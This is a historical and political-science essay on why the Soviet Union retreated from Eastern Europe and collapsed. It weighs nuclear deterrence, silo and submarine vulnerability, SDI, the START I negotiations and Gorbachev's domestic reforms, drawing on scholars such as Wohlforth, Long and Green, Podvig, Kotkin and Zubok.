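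Nuclear weapons are only one of the differences between 1918 and 1991. A world war was under way in 1918, while in 1991 the Soviet Union's neighbours were at peace and showed little interest in taking its land. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S. and Russian Nuclear Concepts, Past and Present* raises the same difficulty about the United States, suggesting that an invasion would probably be no more likely if Washington scrapped all its strategic nuclear forces tomorrow. The answer is less obvious for the Soviet Union, which had long land borders and worse memories of invasion. The peace of 1991 is what the theory predicts, but it is weak evidence of deterrence because the neighbours showed so little interest in attacking.

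### Why a secure state might give up its buffer

Daniel Deudney of Johns Hopkins University and G. John Ikenberry of Princeton made the bolder argument in *The International Sources of Soviet Change* (1991/92) and restated it in *Pushing and pulling* (2011). They argue that Gorbachev faced a safer world than earlier Soviet leaders had. More of the states around him were unaggressive. Nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from the fear of losing territory to an invader and made its own expansion too dangerous. Military parity with the West added to its sense of safety. The shared danger of nuclear war gave both sides a strong reason to come to terms.

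The same reasoning extends to Eastern Europe. A buffer state gives the defender distance and time against a ground army, but little of either against a missile. If the threat of retaliation already deters a ground invasion, the defender does not need the distance. The buffer then loses most of its military value while costing as much as before, so a government that is short of money can sensibly give it up.

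This reasoning is good but incomplete. The threat of nuclear retaliation is credible against a march on Moscow but much less credible against the seizure of a border district, where troops and territory still help. Losing a buffer can also reduce warning time, because missiles in Poland would reach Moscow sooner than missiles in Nebraska. That mattered to the Soviet Union because its deterrent relied on launching land-based missiles within minutes, although the INF Treaty had just banned the ground-launched missiles that would have made the problem worst.

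Some of what Gorbachev did fits the argument. His troop cuts of December 1988 came while the number of Soviet strategic warheads was still rising. A government that trusted its missiles to protect the homeland would have cut troops first, but so would one that found it easier to send conscripts home than to stop weapons programmes already under way.

The argument would be stronger if Soviet leaders had told each other that missiles made the buffer unnecessary. The evidence in *Ideology and the Cold War* (Wohlforth, 2000) is mostly about the burden of keeping the allies. Wohlforth argues that using force to keep them would have saved only a small part of Soviet power and would have hastened the decline by uniting the West, tightening its sanctions and locking Moscow into the arrangements that were draining it. East Germany was almost bankrupt by November 1989 and needed new Western loans,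 which a crackdown would have cut off. These are strong reasons for letting an ally go, and they would have applied even if the Soviet Union had had no nuclear weapons.

### Declining powers that chose war

Wohlforth says a declining great power has three choices. It can turn to preventive war, conquest or intimidation, it can defend what it has, or it can retrench by appeasing its rival and cutting commitments while it repairs its economy.

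Germany and Japan both went to war when they expected their positions to weaken. In 1914, Germany's chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, expected Russia to finish a large rearmament programme by about 1917 and thought Germany's chances would be worse after that. In the summer of 1941, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off Japan's oil, leaving it with reserves for perhaps two years. Japan's leaders attacked the United States, which had a far larger economy, rather than withdraw from China.

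Waltz's third example resembles the Soviet case more closely. In 1914 the leaders of Austria-Hungary preferred an inconclusive war to the risk that a Greater Serbia would break up their empire from within. The Soviet Union was also an empire of many nations, and it broke up along national lines.

None of these three governments expected its own society to be destroyed within hours if the gamble failed. German generals hoped to defeat France in weeks, and Japanese leaders hoped early victories would persuade Washington to negotiate. Soviet leaders in 1988 could not hope for anything similar from a war with the United States. Mutual assured destruction is therefore a plausible reason Soviet decline did not end in a great war.

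Wohlforth gives nuclear weapons a smaller role. He thinks a rational challenger that knows it is much weaker will not start a preventive war even without nuclear weapons to deter it, and that they only reinforce this restraint. Japan is a problem for his argument because its leaders knew how much more the United States could produce and attacked anyway. If conventional weakness does not reliably restrain a desperate government, the threat of nuclear retaliation probably mattered more than he allows.

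However, the comparison explains only why the Soviet Union did not lash out, not why it retrenched instead of holding its position. NATO was no more likely to drive the Soviet army out of East Germany than to march on Moscow. The arsenal therefore made it safe either to stay or to leave, so something else must have led the Soviet Union to withdraw.

The Soviet Union's circumstances also differed from Japan's in ways that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union exported oil, so an oil embargo could not force its leaders to decide within two years, as one had forced Japan's. Gorbachev could also expect a friendlier Western response to a retreat than Japan could in 1941. Britain cut its commitments before 1914 without nuclear weapons, so a declining power does not need them to retreat peacefully.

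### Why the retreat did not come in 1970

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had over a thousand intercontinental missiles, many in hardened silos, and most scholars think it could have retaliated after any American attack. If the security of being able to retaliate makes a state willing to give up its buffer, the Soviet Union should have been willing then.

Instead, the Soviet Union intervened directly or indirectly in Angola, Mozambique and Ethiopia in the 1970s and invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The political scientist Jack Snyder (1988) writes that Brezhnev believed a better military balance and support for "progressive forces" in the Third World would shift world politics in Moscow's favour. Nina Tannenwald, in Gavin's roundtable, counts Russia's more recent attack on Ukraine among the things leaders would not do if they behaved as the theory predicts. Moscow has therefore expanded,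 retreated and expanded again with the same kind of arsenal.

Defenders of the safe-retreat argument can reply that nuclear security made the retreat possible but did not trigger it. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that economic pressure triggered it. In a separate article, Wohlforth adds that the Soviet Union competed well enough for the first three decades of the Cold War. Leaders who think they are competing well have no reason to give up territory, however safe they feel, but by 1988 Soviet leaders no longer thought they were competing well.

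Deudney and Ikenberry (2011), in *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, accept much of this. They agree that an internal crisis was a necessary precondition, and deny only that it settled the outcome. They also think Soviet leaders had to recognise how safe they were, and that this recognition depended on Gorbachev's mixture of liberal internationalism and progressive Marxism. In their account, Reagan mattered because he unexpectedly came to share Gorbachev's view of nuclear danger, which differed from the usual view in both governments. They reject the claim that Reagan's arms build-up forced Moscow to yield, arguing that his assertiveness hardly changed the balance of power but prompted leaders to learn how dangerous the rivalry had become. They call both men anomalies and say their opportunity was brief.

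This reply addresses the timing, but it weakens the argument by making nuclear security one condition among several, alongside an economic crisis, an unusual ideology and two unusual leaders. Nuclear security probably made the retreat easier to accept, especially for officers who remembered 1941, but nobody can show that the retreat depended on it.

### What a minimal deterrent would have saved

Soviet military spending is a harder problem for this view. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a National Interest essay on Waltz's work, quotes his claim that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". Waltz applied the point to Moscow in a 1993 article, arguing that nuclear weapons favour a status quo power with a smaller economy because it can deter attack without ruining itself. If he was right, the Soviet Union could have deterred attack without a first-rate military. Yet he says in the same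 article that Andropov and Gorbachev realised a third-rate economy could not support one.

Around 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried a cheaper policy of making large cuts in conventional forces and relying on a minimal nuclear deterrent. The United States was already ahead in strategic weapons, but in those years it began what Waltz calls the largest peacetime build-up the world had seen, and the Soviet Union soon followed. Snyder describes Brezhnev's subsequent policy as overcommitted and expensive, although purchases of strategic weapons levelled off in the mid-1970s.

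A minimal deterrent would save a share of national output equal to b × s × f, where b is the defence burden, s is the share of military spending that goes to strategic nuclear forces, and f is the fraction of that nuclear spending a smaller force would make unnecessary. Any figure for s is as doubtful as the estimates of b, so it is safer to try a range of values than to rely on one.

The value of f depends on how small a deterrent can be. In 2000 Waltz thought about twenty Chinese long-range missiles might be enough to deter the United States, because Washington could not be sure of destroying them all. Glaser's estimates imply a larger force. If a country needs 200 warheads after an attack that destroys nine in ten, it must start with 2,000, which is about 18 per cent of the Soviet strategic force in 1988. Spending would fall by a smaller proportion than the number of warheads, since warning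 radars and command networks cost nearly as much for a small force as for a large one. The table uses an assumed fall in spending of three quarters.

| Assumed share of military spending on strategic forces | Saving if the defence burden was 12% of output | 16% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% of output | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 5.6% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what Moscow spent. They show that the exact size of a minimal deterrent matters less than one might expect. If military spending took 16 per cent of output and strategic forces took 20 per cent of that spending, a minimal deterrent would have saved 2.4 per cent of output. That is a little more than one year's growth at the rates of the early 1980s, and about a quarter of the 1988 budget deficit. Scrapping every strategic weapon would have saved only 3.2 per cent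 of output, while halving all the other forces would have saved 6.4 per cent. Smaller strategic programmes would also have freed some engineers and scientists, but a minimal deterrent alone would not have rescued the Soviet economy.

Most of the spending that needs explaining was therefore probably on conventional forces, and the theory's defenders have a decent explanation for it. Waltz says that the United States needed only part of its forces to deter an attack on itself, and that the rest protected Western Europe, the Persian Gulf, north-east Asia and other regions. Soviet leaders gave their army a similar task. *War and the Army*, a Soviet book from 1977, states that a socialist army must defend the whole socialist system, not only its own country. If the money went to that task, much of it paid for a position abroad rather than safety at home, and Moscow could cut its costs by giving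 up that position and still be safe.

That answer does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted 11,000 strategic warheads. Jervis blamed "conventionalization", the habit of applying ideas from earlier wars to nuclear weapons. In those wars, destroying more of the enemy's forces did protect one's own people. Other defenders of the theory blame military organisations that pushed for bigger forces. If either explanation is right, the theory may still be sound advice, but it describes poorly how governments behave.

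Green disagrees with both explanations. According to the summary of his book in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), he thinks governments had rational reasons to keep building, because technological change could undermine a second strike that looked secure. He read thousands of declassified American documents and found little sign that the armed forces drove the competition. Glaser replied that Green underestimates military influence and that the nuclear balance was less delicate than he claims. Their dispute is mainly about American policy, and two of the reviewers asked how far Green's theory applies to other countries, including the Soviet Union. If Soviet leaders built so many warheads because they doubted that a smaller force would survive, they did not feel the security that supposedly made the retreat safe.

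## The view that falling behind put the arsenal itself in doubt

The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that Soviet leaders doubted their deterrent, and had good reason to. In their view, a secure second-strike capability needs constant upkeep, which gets harder as a rival pulls ahead in technology, and by the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared they could not keep up. They made this case in two joint articles, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) and *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), and Green developed it in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020).

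If they are right, premise 1 is doubtful, and the Soviet case shows a different and perhaps worse danger, which is that a rival's economic growth can weaken the deterrent itself.

### Upkeep and constitutional fitness

Jervis and Glaser both assumed that each superpower could cheaply undo whatever the other built, but Glaser added the condition that both countries be economically and technically capable. Long objects in *Variable MADness* that the Soviet Union stopped meeting that condition.

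He and Green explain why with the idea of constitutional fitness. A state is constitutionally fit for a contest if its political and economic arrangements are good at producing the resources the contest demands, extracting them from society, and directing them to the right weapons. The same arrangements can suit one contest and not the next, and a state's fitness matters relative to its rival's.

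In the 1950s and 1960s the nuclear contest rewarded quantity. The Soviet state could take what it wanted from its people and mass-produce missiles. The American government had better technology, but Congress and the public limited what it could take. By the mid-to-late 1960s the Soviet Union had built enough weapons to establish mutual assured destruction. The contest then turned to accurate warheads, quiet submarines, sensors and stealth, which Soviet institutions were much worse at producing. Green thinks this explains why American governments pursued arms control and new weapons at the same time. They wanted treaties to cap numbers, where Moscow was strong, without restricting quality.

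Green also claims that a country can gain from this kind of competition without ever escaping mutual assured destruction. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, wrote in 1959 that a retaliatory force has to clear six hurdles, such as surviving the first strike and getting through the enemy's defences, and that clearing only some of them achieves nothing. Green disagrees, arguing that if one side makes even a few of these hurdles harder to clear, the other cannot be sure how far that progress will go and has to spend money on countering it. Henry Kissinger expected weapons that threatened Soviet missiles to have this effect. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, defended the new MX missile partly by arguing that Moscow would have to spend more on protecting its silos.

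In the roundtable by Talmadge and colleagues on Green's book, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that if effort and money can shift the nuclear balance in ways that matter politically, relative economic strength can help decide who wins the political conflict. That would connect the economic and nuclear explanations of the Soviet retreat, but the connection depends on how far the balance really shifted.

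### Submarines and silos

A former American intelligence official told Long and Green that in the 1970s the United States could have destroyed every deployed Soviet submarine "on a signal". They describe him as very senior and unusually cautious, but he is one anonymous witness. Glaser accepts the general point that Soviet missile submarines were more vulnerable than outside experts knew at the time. Long adds that the Soviet navy built only a few quiet boats, built them late, and kept its submarines in defended waters near the Soviet coast, where they were still at risk.

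This damaged the Soviet Union less than it would have damaged the United States, because the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) cites an American estimate that in 1980 land-based missiles carried 75 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads and 24 per cent of American ones. The security of the Soviet deterrent therefore depended mainly on whether missiles in silos could survive.

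A warhead's chance of destroying a silo depends on two distances. One is the lethal radius *r*, within which the explosion destroys the silo. The other is the circular error probable *c*, the radius of the circle around the target in which half of all warheads land. The usual formula for a single warhead is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

If both distances are 300 metres, the warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo. Halving *c* to 150 metres raises that to 94 per cent. To bring it back to 50 per cent, the defender has to halve the lethal radius too, which takes a silo about eight times as strong, because blast pressure close to a nuclear explosion falls roughly with the cube of the distance. Better guidance therefore overcomes silo hardening fairly quickly, and it depended on the electronics and precision engineering in which the United States was ahead.

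Soviet silos were also weaker than Washington believed. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the party secretary for the defence industry, to work out how strong they were. In 1979 only 334 of 1,398 silos could withstand 100 atmospheres, and 580 could withstand no more than 10. American intelligence estimated that Soviet silos were at least three times as strong as the best of these. By 1985 the share built to the 100-atmosphere standard had risen only from 24 to 31 per cent, and the government seems never to have carried out its plan to strengthen all the others to that standard.

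Podvig concludes from these figures that about 300 Soviet intercontinental missiles would have survived an American first strike in 1979, and fewer in later years as American missiles improved. American intelligence expected about 650 to survive. This overestimate helped deterrence, because deterrence depends on the retaliation an attacker expects. But it also meant Soviet planners had more reason to worry than Americans realised.

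Even so, the 300 missiles carried at least 800 warheads, since more than 200 of them were multiple-warhead types that carried at least four each. In Glaser's example, an attacker has to leave fewer than 200 warheads intact.

Even the most alarming forecast in Green's evidence would also have left the Soviet Union above Glaser's threshold. In 1976 State Department officials told Kissinger that once the United States had deployed the MX, a first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads, which they called "a reasonably close approximation of a disarming first strike". The Soviet Union had roughly 10,000 strategic warheads in 1985, so the remaining 10 per cent would be about 1,000, or five times the threshold. If half of those failed or never received the order to launch, 500 would remain. The MX also entered service later than the forecast assumed,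 in late 1986, and the United States deployed only fifty.

By then the Soviet Union had begun to deploy mobile missiles. Podvig's table for 1990 lists 288 single-warhead Topol missiles on trucks and 33 ten-warhead missiles on trains, or 618 warheads in all. If a third of those warheads had survived, the mobile force alone would have had about 200 left. Glaser doubts that this force would have been enough for the future, partly because it had too few missiles and partly because Soviet crews operated them in ways that made them easier to find. But Cameron quotes an internal admission by American officials in the 1980s that the United States could not effectively target mobile missiles and was unlikely to be able to soon.

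Green and Glaser disagree less than the title of Green's book suggests. Green finds that mutual assured destruction lasted throughout the Cold War, though he thinks the United States came close to escaping it under some conditions. Glaser concedes that Soviet leaders probably had reason at times to be unsure whether they could still destroy American society in the future. He admits that this conflicts with the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that a superpower can always stay confident in its deterrent if it responds to threats.

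### What Soviet officials were afraid of

Soviet specialists worried from the late 1960s that their silos were vulnerable, when the country was only just catching up in numbers. Yuri Mozzhorin, who headed a leading missile research institute, recalled telling Brezhnev that only a guaranteed ability to retaliate would deter an attack. His opponents preferred to keep the existing vulnerable missiles, which would have been useful mainly for striking first. The dispute was so bitter that participants called it the "small civil war". Mozzhorin's side won, and the country began introducing stronger silos in 1974.

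Cameron writes that by the late 1970s Soviet policymakers feared that more accurate American warheads and new cruise missiles would push the Soviet Union back into inferiority, and that Washington was preparing either to win a nuclear war or to use the threat of one to make them submit. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs of a coming nuclear attack. Long and Green concluded from Russian and Western archival documents and post-Cold War testimony that the fear was acute by the early 1980s.

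It is harder to establish exactly what the officials feared. A commenter on *Variable MADness* agrees that Soviet leaders were afraid of an American attack, but denies that they expected to lose the ability to retaliate. In the commenter's view, they trusted their own arsenal but feared that the United States would believe it could fight and win a nuclear war. Leaders with either fear would order stronger silos and put their spies on alert, so those measures don't show which fear Soviet leaders had.

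Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was the best-known officer to warn about Western technology. His case supports the comment, because he was alarmed about the next conventional war but fairly calm about the nuclear deterrent. The American journalist Leslie Gelb, who interviewed him in 1983, later recalled him saying that modern military power rested on computers, and that the Soviet Union could not catch up without an economic revolution, which might in turn require a political one. In May 1984 Ogarkov told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* that accurate long-range conventional weapons were becoming almost as destructive as nuclear ones. He also said that a disarming nuclear strike was getting harder, because each side now had so many missiles of different kinds.

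Ogarkov was speaking in a public interview, where a chief of staff was unlikely to admit that his missiles were vulnerable. But he was frank about other weaknesses, and he used the argument to claim that more nuclear weapons were pointless and that the money should go to advanced conventional arms. He would have had little reason to argue for that if he privately expected the Soviet Union to lose its ability to strike back.

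Backward electronics also caused trouble for the nuclear forces. In the late 1970s Soviet engineers exposed missile parts to underground nuclear tests and found that electronic components were the weak point. They had to redesign the guidance systems around radiation-resistant parts, which performed worse and failed more often. According to Podvig, the work was slow and expensive but largely finished by 1986. In this case the technological gap made a secure second strike more expensive, but still achievable.

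### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". According to a popular account of the end of the Cold War, SDI confronted Moscow with a technological race it could not afford, and Moscow gave in.

SDI worried Soviet leaders because a defence that could not protect the United States from a full Soviet attack might still protect it from the weaker retaliation possible after an American first strike. If 1,000 Soviet warheads survived the first strike and the defence stopped 80 per cent of them, 200 would get through. The same defence would let through 2,000 warheads from an intact force of 10,000. Soviet leaders therefore accused Reagan of seeking the ability to strike first. They saw SDI as part of a pattern that included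 the new American missiles in Europe, which could reach Soviet territory at very short notice.

In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) reconstructs the Soviet response, again largely from Kataev's papers. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless saw a chance to get money for its own projects, and in July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes, one mainly for ground-based defences and the other for weapons in space. Many of the projects predated Reagan's speech. The decree funded research to make a defence possible by 1995 but did not commit the government to building one.

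The best-known project, Skif, had been developing a laser for attacking satellites since 1976. It still had no suitable laser in 1985, so the industry received orders to launch a mock-up. By early 1987 Gorbachev was negotiating for limits on space weapons, and a Soviet test of one would have embarrassed him. Officials removed the experiments that looked like weapons tests, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

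Meanwhile Soviet engineers had found cheaper ways to respond. In July 1987 they presented a set of countermeasures that would make missiles harder to hit, and weapons for attacking the satellites an American defence would depend on. Faster-burning engines would shorten the time when a rising missile is easiest to see, rotating the missile would spread a laser's heat over its surface, and decoys would hide the warheads. One design gave a missile five to ten separate second stages, so the defence would face many targets early in the flight. Most of these ideas used proven technology. The government kept the missile countermeasures as a contingency plan and never deployed them, but Podvig argues that having the plan gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts.

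Podvig concludes that SDI hindered arms control more than it helped. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered large reductions, then withdrew them when Reagan would not limit the programme. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, disagrees. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* reports that he believes SDI played some part in ending the Cold War and in the Soviet dissolution. Yonas has an obvious interest in the question, but "some part" is a modest claim, and Podvig's evidence does not rule it out. SDI worried the Soviet leadership and helped Soviet industry win support for expensive research. Podvig's evidence counts heavily against the stronger claim that Moscow yielded because it could not afford a response.

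### The cost of parity and the cost of enough

A critic commenting on Long's essay argues that the Soviet Union could have maintained mutual assured destruction "without any problems", and that it struggled because it wanted parity, meaning forces equal to those of the United States. The alternative is sufficiency, the minimal deterrent that Waltz thought was enough. A state seeking parity has to pay to match whatever its rival builds, while sufficiency costs more only if the rival becomes able to destroy more of the state's own force.

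The gap between sufficiency and parity depends on how much of the force would survive an attack. A country that needs *W* warheads left after an attack, and expects a share *s* of its force to survive, must start with *W/s*. With *W* at 200, it needs 2,000 warheads if 10 per cent survive, 4,000 if 5 per cent survive and 10,000 if 2 per cent survive. Sufficiency is therefore much cheaper than parity until the rival can destroy nearly the whole force. The poorer country then needs about as many warheads as the Soviet Union had.

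The critic is right about the 1980s, based on the available figures. Podvig's estimate for 1979 implies that about 21 per cent of Soviet silo-based missiles would have survived, and the State Department's pessimistic forecast for the following decade implies that a little over 10 per cent of the whole force would have. Long would be right if the surviving share had been heading for 2 per cent. That was possible in the longer run, but mobile missiles were raising the share again.

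Podvig's account of why the Soviet force grew also suggests that Moscow had room to economise. Around 1970, planners set a target of 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s, and they meant to stay at that level. They developed three multiple-warhead missiles at once, largely to keep rival design bureaus content and to save money on converting silos. Podvig blames the build-up mainly on the military industry's inertia and the lack of anyone able to restrain it. He does not deny that fear of a first strike mattered, since planners chose multiple warheads partly so that more would be left for retaliation. But a government concerned only with safety could have bought one type of missile instead of three.

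### How START I came to reflect American terms

The START negotiations show the Soviet retreat from parity. Both governments said they wanted "strategic stability", a term American theorists had used since the 1960s for a balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Cameron argues that each used the phrase to defend its own weapons. Washington said the threat to stability came from the large Soviet missiles in silos, which were both dangerous and vulnerable, and said little about the growing accuracy of its own submarine missiles. Moscow said it came from American missile defences and cruise missiles. Cameron's comparison of the 1985 opening positions with the 1991 treaty shows that the American version prevailed.

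| Issue | Soviet position, 1985 | American position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | New limits, linked to cuts in offensive weapons | No link and no new limits | No link and no new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | No special cuts | Deeper cuts than for other weapons | Soviet force halved, from 308 to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | Ban on ranges over 600 km | No limits | Up to 880 nuclear missiles each, unverified and outside the main limits |
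| Air-launched cruise missiles | Ban on ranges over 600 km | Allowed | Allowed, with American bombers that could carry 20 counted as carrying 10 |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Allowed | Banned | Allowed, up to 1,100 warheads |

The counting rules allowed both sides to deploy more warheads than the limit of 6,000. According to a Soviet analysis, the United States would be able to deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. American officials expected a wider gap, of 9,500 to 7,000. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had explained the purpose of the proposals to Reagan by saying, "We want to affect their force structure." Gorbachev knew the exchange was uneven and complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds".

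Gorbachev accepted it partly because he thought such margins unimportant. In May 1987 he told the Politburo that the country was safe because any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation, and that if they insisted on matching the Americans rifle for rifle, they could forget about building socialism. Foreign Ministry experts thought the heavy missiles in silos were increasingly exposed, so they welcomed a treaty that would push the armed forces towards mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. Gorbachev also hoped that generosity would bring concessions, but it mostly did not.

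Cameron argues that Soviet economic weakness was the main reason the United States could hold out longer. That explanation fits the later Soviet concessions better than the early ones. Gorbachev agreed to halve the heavy missiles in October 1986 and accepted most of the American warhead limits by the end of 1987, before the economy had broken down. In September 1989 Moscow gave up the formal link between START and missile defence and let sea-launched cruise missiles stay outside the main limits. In the summer of 1991 Gorbachev hurried to settle the last disputes before a meeting of the leading Western economies, where he hoped to get aid.

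Moscow stayed close to its original position on only one major issue, mobile missiles, which did most to keep its second strike secure. Even there it accepted peacetime bases of only five square kilometres, which made the missiles easier to find. It gave way on SDI after its engineers had worked out how to defeat a missile defence, and on cruise missiles, which added to the American threat but could not find mobile launchers hidden in forests. These choices look like those of a government that had stopped paying for parity but still meant to keep enough weapons to retaliate. If an attack had destroyed nine in ten of a force of 7,400 warheads, 740 would have survived.

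### Capability, fear and policy

Long and Green's work supports three claims that are easy to confuse: that the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union, that Soviet leaders feared it could, and that this fear changed what they did.

The claim about capability is the weakest. No evidence in this dispute shows a year when an American president could have expected a first strike to leave fewer than a few hundred Soviet warheads, and Green does not claim there was one. Long goes further, writing that mutual assured destruction was "perhaps even already gone at the end". The Soviet Union had mobile missiles in 1990, so this is hard to accept without better evidence about how many the United States could have found.

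Fear is much better documented, but it varied between people and over time. Missile specialists were afraid from the late 1960s, and many leaders had some form of that fear around 1980. In 1987, Gorbachev did not talk as if he doubted the Soviet deterrent.

Fear clearly changed Soviet weapons policy. It helped to produce stronger silos, mobile missiles, warning satellites and automated command systems, most of them begun well before 1985. But fear does not explain the retreat from Eastern Europe, because the most fearful leaders, those of the late 1970s and early 1980s, kept their army in Germany, and it was Gorbachev, who was less afraid, who later withdrew it.

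Fear for the arsenal may still have contributed through the spending it caused. Money spent on hardening silos and hiding missiles could not be spent elsewhere, as Kissinger and Brown had hoped. But strategic forces were probably a minor part of Soviet military spending, and protecting them was only part of that, so the effect on the whole economy cannot have been very large. The effect on the supply of the best engineers and the scarcest electronics may have been greater, but nobody has measured it.

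Premise 1 therefore holds for 1985–1991, although the margin was narrower than most Western scholars believed at the time. It would be harder to defend if the Soviet Union had kept competing, and falling behind, until 2000. By then the United States would have had many more accurate submarine missiles and better ways of finding mobile launchers, and Moscow would have had to respond with an economy growing slowly or not at all.

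## The view that the collapse was made at home

By 1991 the Soviet government had stopped functioning, although its nuclear deterrent still worked. Some historians think the United States had little to do with the government's failure. They believe the country was poor and stagnant in 1985 but in no danger of collapse, and that its own leaders brought it down over the next six years by trying to improve it. If they are right, premise 2, that the rival's superiority caused the loss, is false for the dissolution and perhaps for part of the retreat.

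### A stable state and its reformers

In *Armageddon Averted*, the historian Stephen Kotkin argues that communist ideology, not military competition, undid the Soviet Union. He writes that the country was "lethargically stable" as late as 1985. He rejects both American arms spending and the failure of central planning as explanations. He blames a series of attempts, from Khrushchev's break with Stalin to Gorbachev's reforms, to change a system that could not be changed without destroying it.

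Kotkin thinks Gorbachev acted out of faith in socialism, not desperation. Gorbachev had grown up with Sputnik and the communist victories in China and Cuba, and he wanted "socialism with a human face", the slogan of the Czechoslovak reformers of 1968. According to the Independent Institute's review of Kotkin's book, most of the population was still strongly attached to socialism, although people typically waited ten years for an apartment. Neither Gorbachev nor the public expected reform to end in collapse.

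Kotkin also has to explain why a state with millions of loyal troops did not use them to try to save itself. Schwarz (2002) reports in *Armageddon Averted*, a review for *The Atlantic*, that Kotkin credits this almost entirely to the "principled restraint" of the Soviet leadership. Nuclear deterrence could have kept Moscow from attacking the West, but it did not affect whether Soviet troops fired on Soviet crowds.

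Vladislav Zubok, a historian at the London School of Economics, blames Gorbachev more than the Soviet system. In *Collapse* (2021), he writes that the country "fell victim to a perfect storm and a hapless captain" (quoted in The Moscow Times, 2022). According to the Wilson Center's summary of the book, he argues that Gorbachev's reforms deprived the government of resources and strengthened the separatists. He calls the collapse mainly a domestic affair but says the United States also played an important role.

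Kotkin and Zubok agree that reform caused the collapse. Kotkin thinks any serious reformer would probably have wrecked the system, while Zubok thinks a more competent one might have saved it.

### From the enterprise law to the republics

Until 1987 Soviet ministries told each factory what to make and took most of its profits. The Law on State Enterprise, which came into force in January 1988, let factories plan part of their own output, keep more of what they earned and elect their managers. The state still fixed most prices and did not let factories go bankrupt, so managers could raise wages or switch to more expensive products without having to compete.

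The Law on Cooperatives of May 1988 legalised private business under another name, and it let cooperatives turn factories' bank money into cash. Soviet planners had kept the two kinds of rouble apart. Workers were paid and shopped in cash, while factories paid each other through bank entries that they could not freely turn into cash. Under the new law, a factory would pay a cooperative from its account for some service, and the cooperative would withdraw the money. People ended up with more cash when the shops had little more to sell.

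Mark Harrison, an economic historian at the University of Warwick, gives figures in *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002) that help to show which policy had which effects. The "overhang" in the table is money that people held only because they could find nothing to buy with it.

| | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit, share of state spending | 4.6% | 11.4% | 13.1% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
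| Growth of average public-sector pay | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |
| Overhang, share of all money | 16% | 17% | 19% | 21% | 23% |
| Price rise needed to clear the shops | 19% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 30% |

Pay growth more than doubled in the enterprise law's first year, which fits the view that the reforms drove it. The reforms explain the deficit less well, because nearly half of its rise between 1985 and 1988 came in 1986, before either law. Oil prices fell by about half that year, and Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol had cut one of the state's best sources of revenue. His government covered almost all of the deficit by creating money, which worsened the overhang of 16 per cent he had inherited.

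In the autumn of 1988 Gorbachev closed most of the Communist Party departments that supervised industry. The party had been the real chain of command, with officials in every region and workplace who could make a ministry or a republic obey Moscow. Gorbachev distrusted it as an obstacle to reform, but he had no replacement ready.

Contested elections to a new national parliament followed in March 1989. Liberal deputies from Moscow lost a crucial vote to the more numerous provincial deputies and then, according to The American Conservative, denounced them as an "aggressive-obedient majority". The 1990 elections to the republics' parliaments did more damage to the Union. In Russia the new deputies chose Boris Yeltsin, Gorbachev's main rival, as their chairman, and on 12 June 1990 they declared Russia sovereign by 907 votes to 13.

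Sovereignty meant that Russian law would override Soviet law on Russian territory, which held about half the Soviet population and most of the oil. Other republics made similar declarations. Their governments then fought the Soviet government over taxes and property, and in 1991 Russia withheld much of the money it owed the Union budget.

The political scientist Mark Beissinger (2023), in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, accepts most of these events but thinks Zubok overemphasizes money and personalities. He gives more weight to glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, which let people protest and discover how many others agreed with them. Nobody in 1987 could imagine Russia claiming sovereignty against the Soviet state, but by mid-1990 politicians of every party supported it.

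Beissinger also doubts that a financial crisis can break up a country. He cites a study of 69 countries between 1900 and 2011, in which 72 per cent had a domestic debt crisis and 94 per cent had a period of runaway inflation. These troubles led to a coup attempt or mass revolt in fewer than 7 per cent of cases, and to a break-up even less often. The comparison is a little unfair, because few of those countries were federations of nations whose constitution gave each member the right to leave. But he better explains who left first. The Baltic republics led the way even though they were among the richest in the Union, which shortages alone don't explain.

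Ukraine is a more mixed case. According to Beissinger, national feeling spread from the west of the republic to the centre during 1990, and the revolutions in Eastern Europe were the turning point. In the south and east, resentment of Moscow and the disorder it had caused was stronger than attachment to Kyiv. A review of *Collapse* in *Nationalities Papers* adds that activists among the Donbas miners hoped for a better deal from Kyiv. Economic failure therefore probably increased the vote for independence, even if it didn't start the movement.

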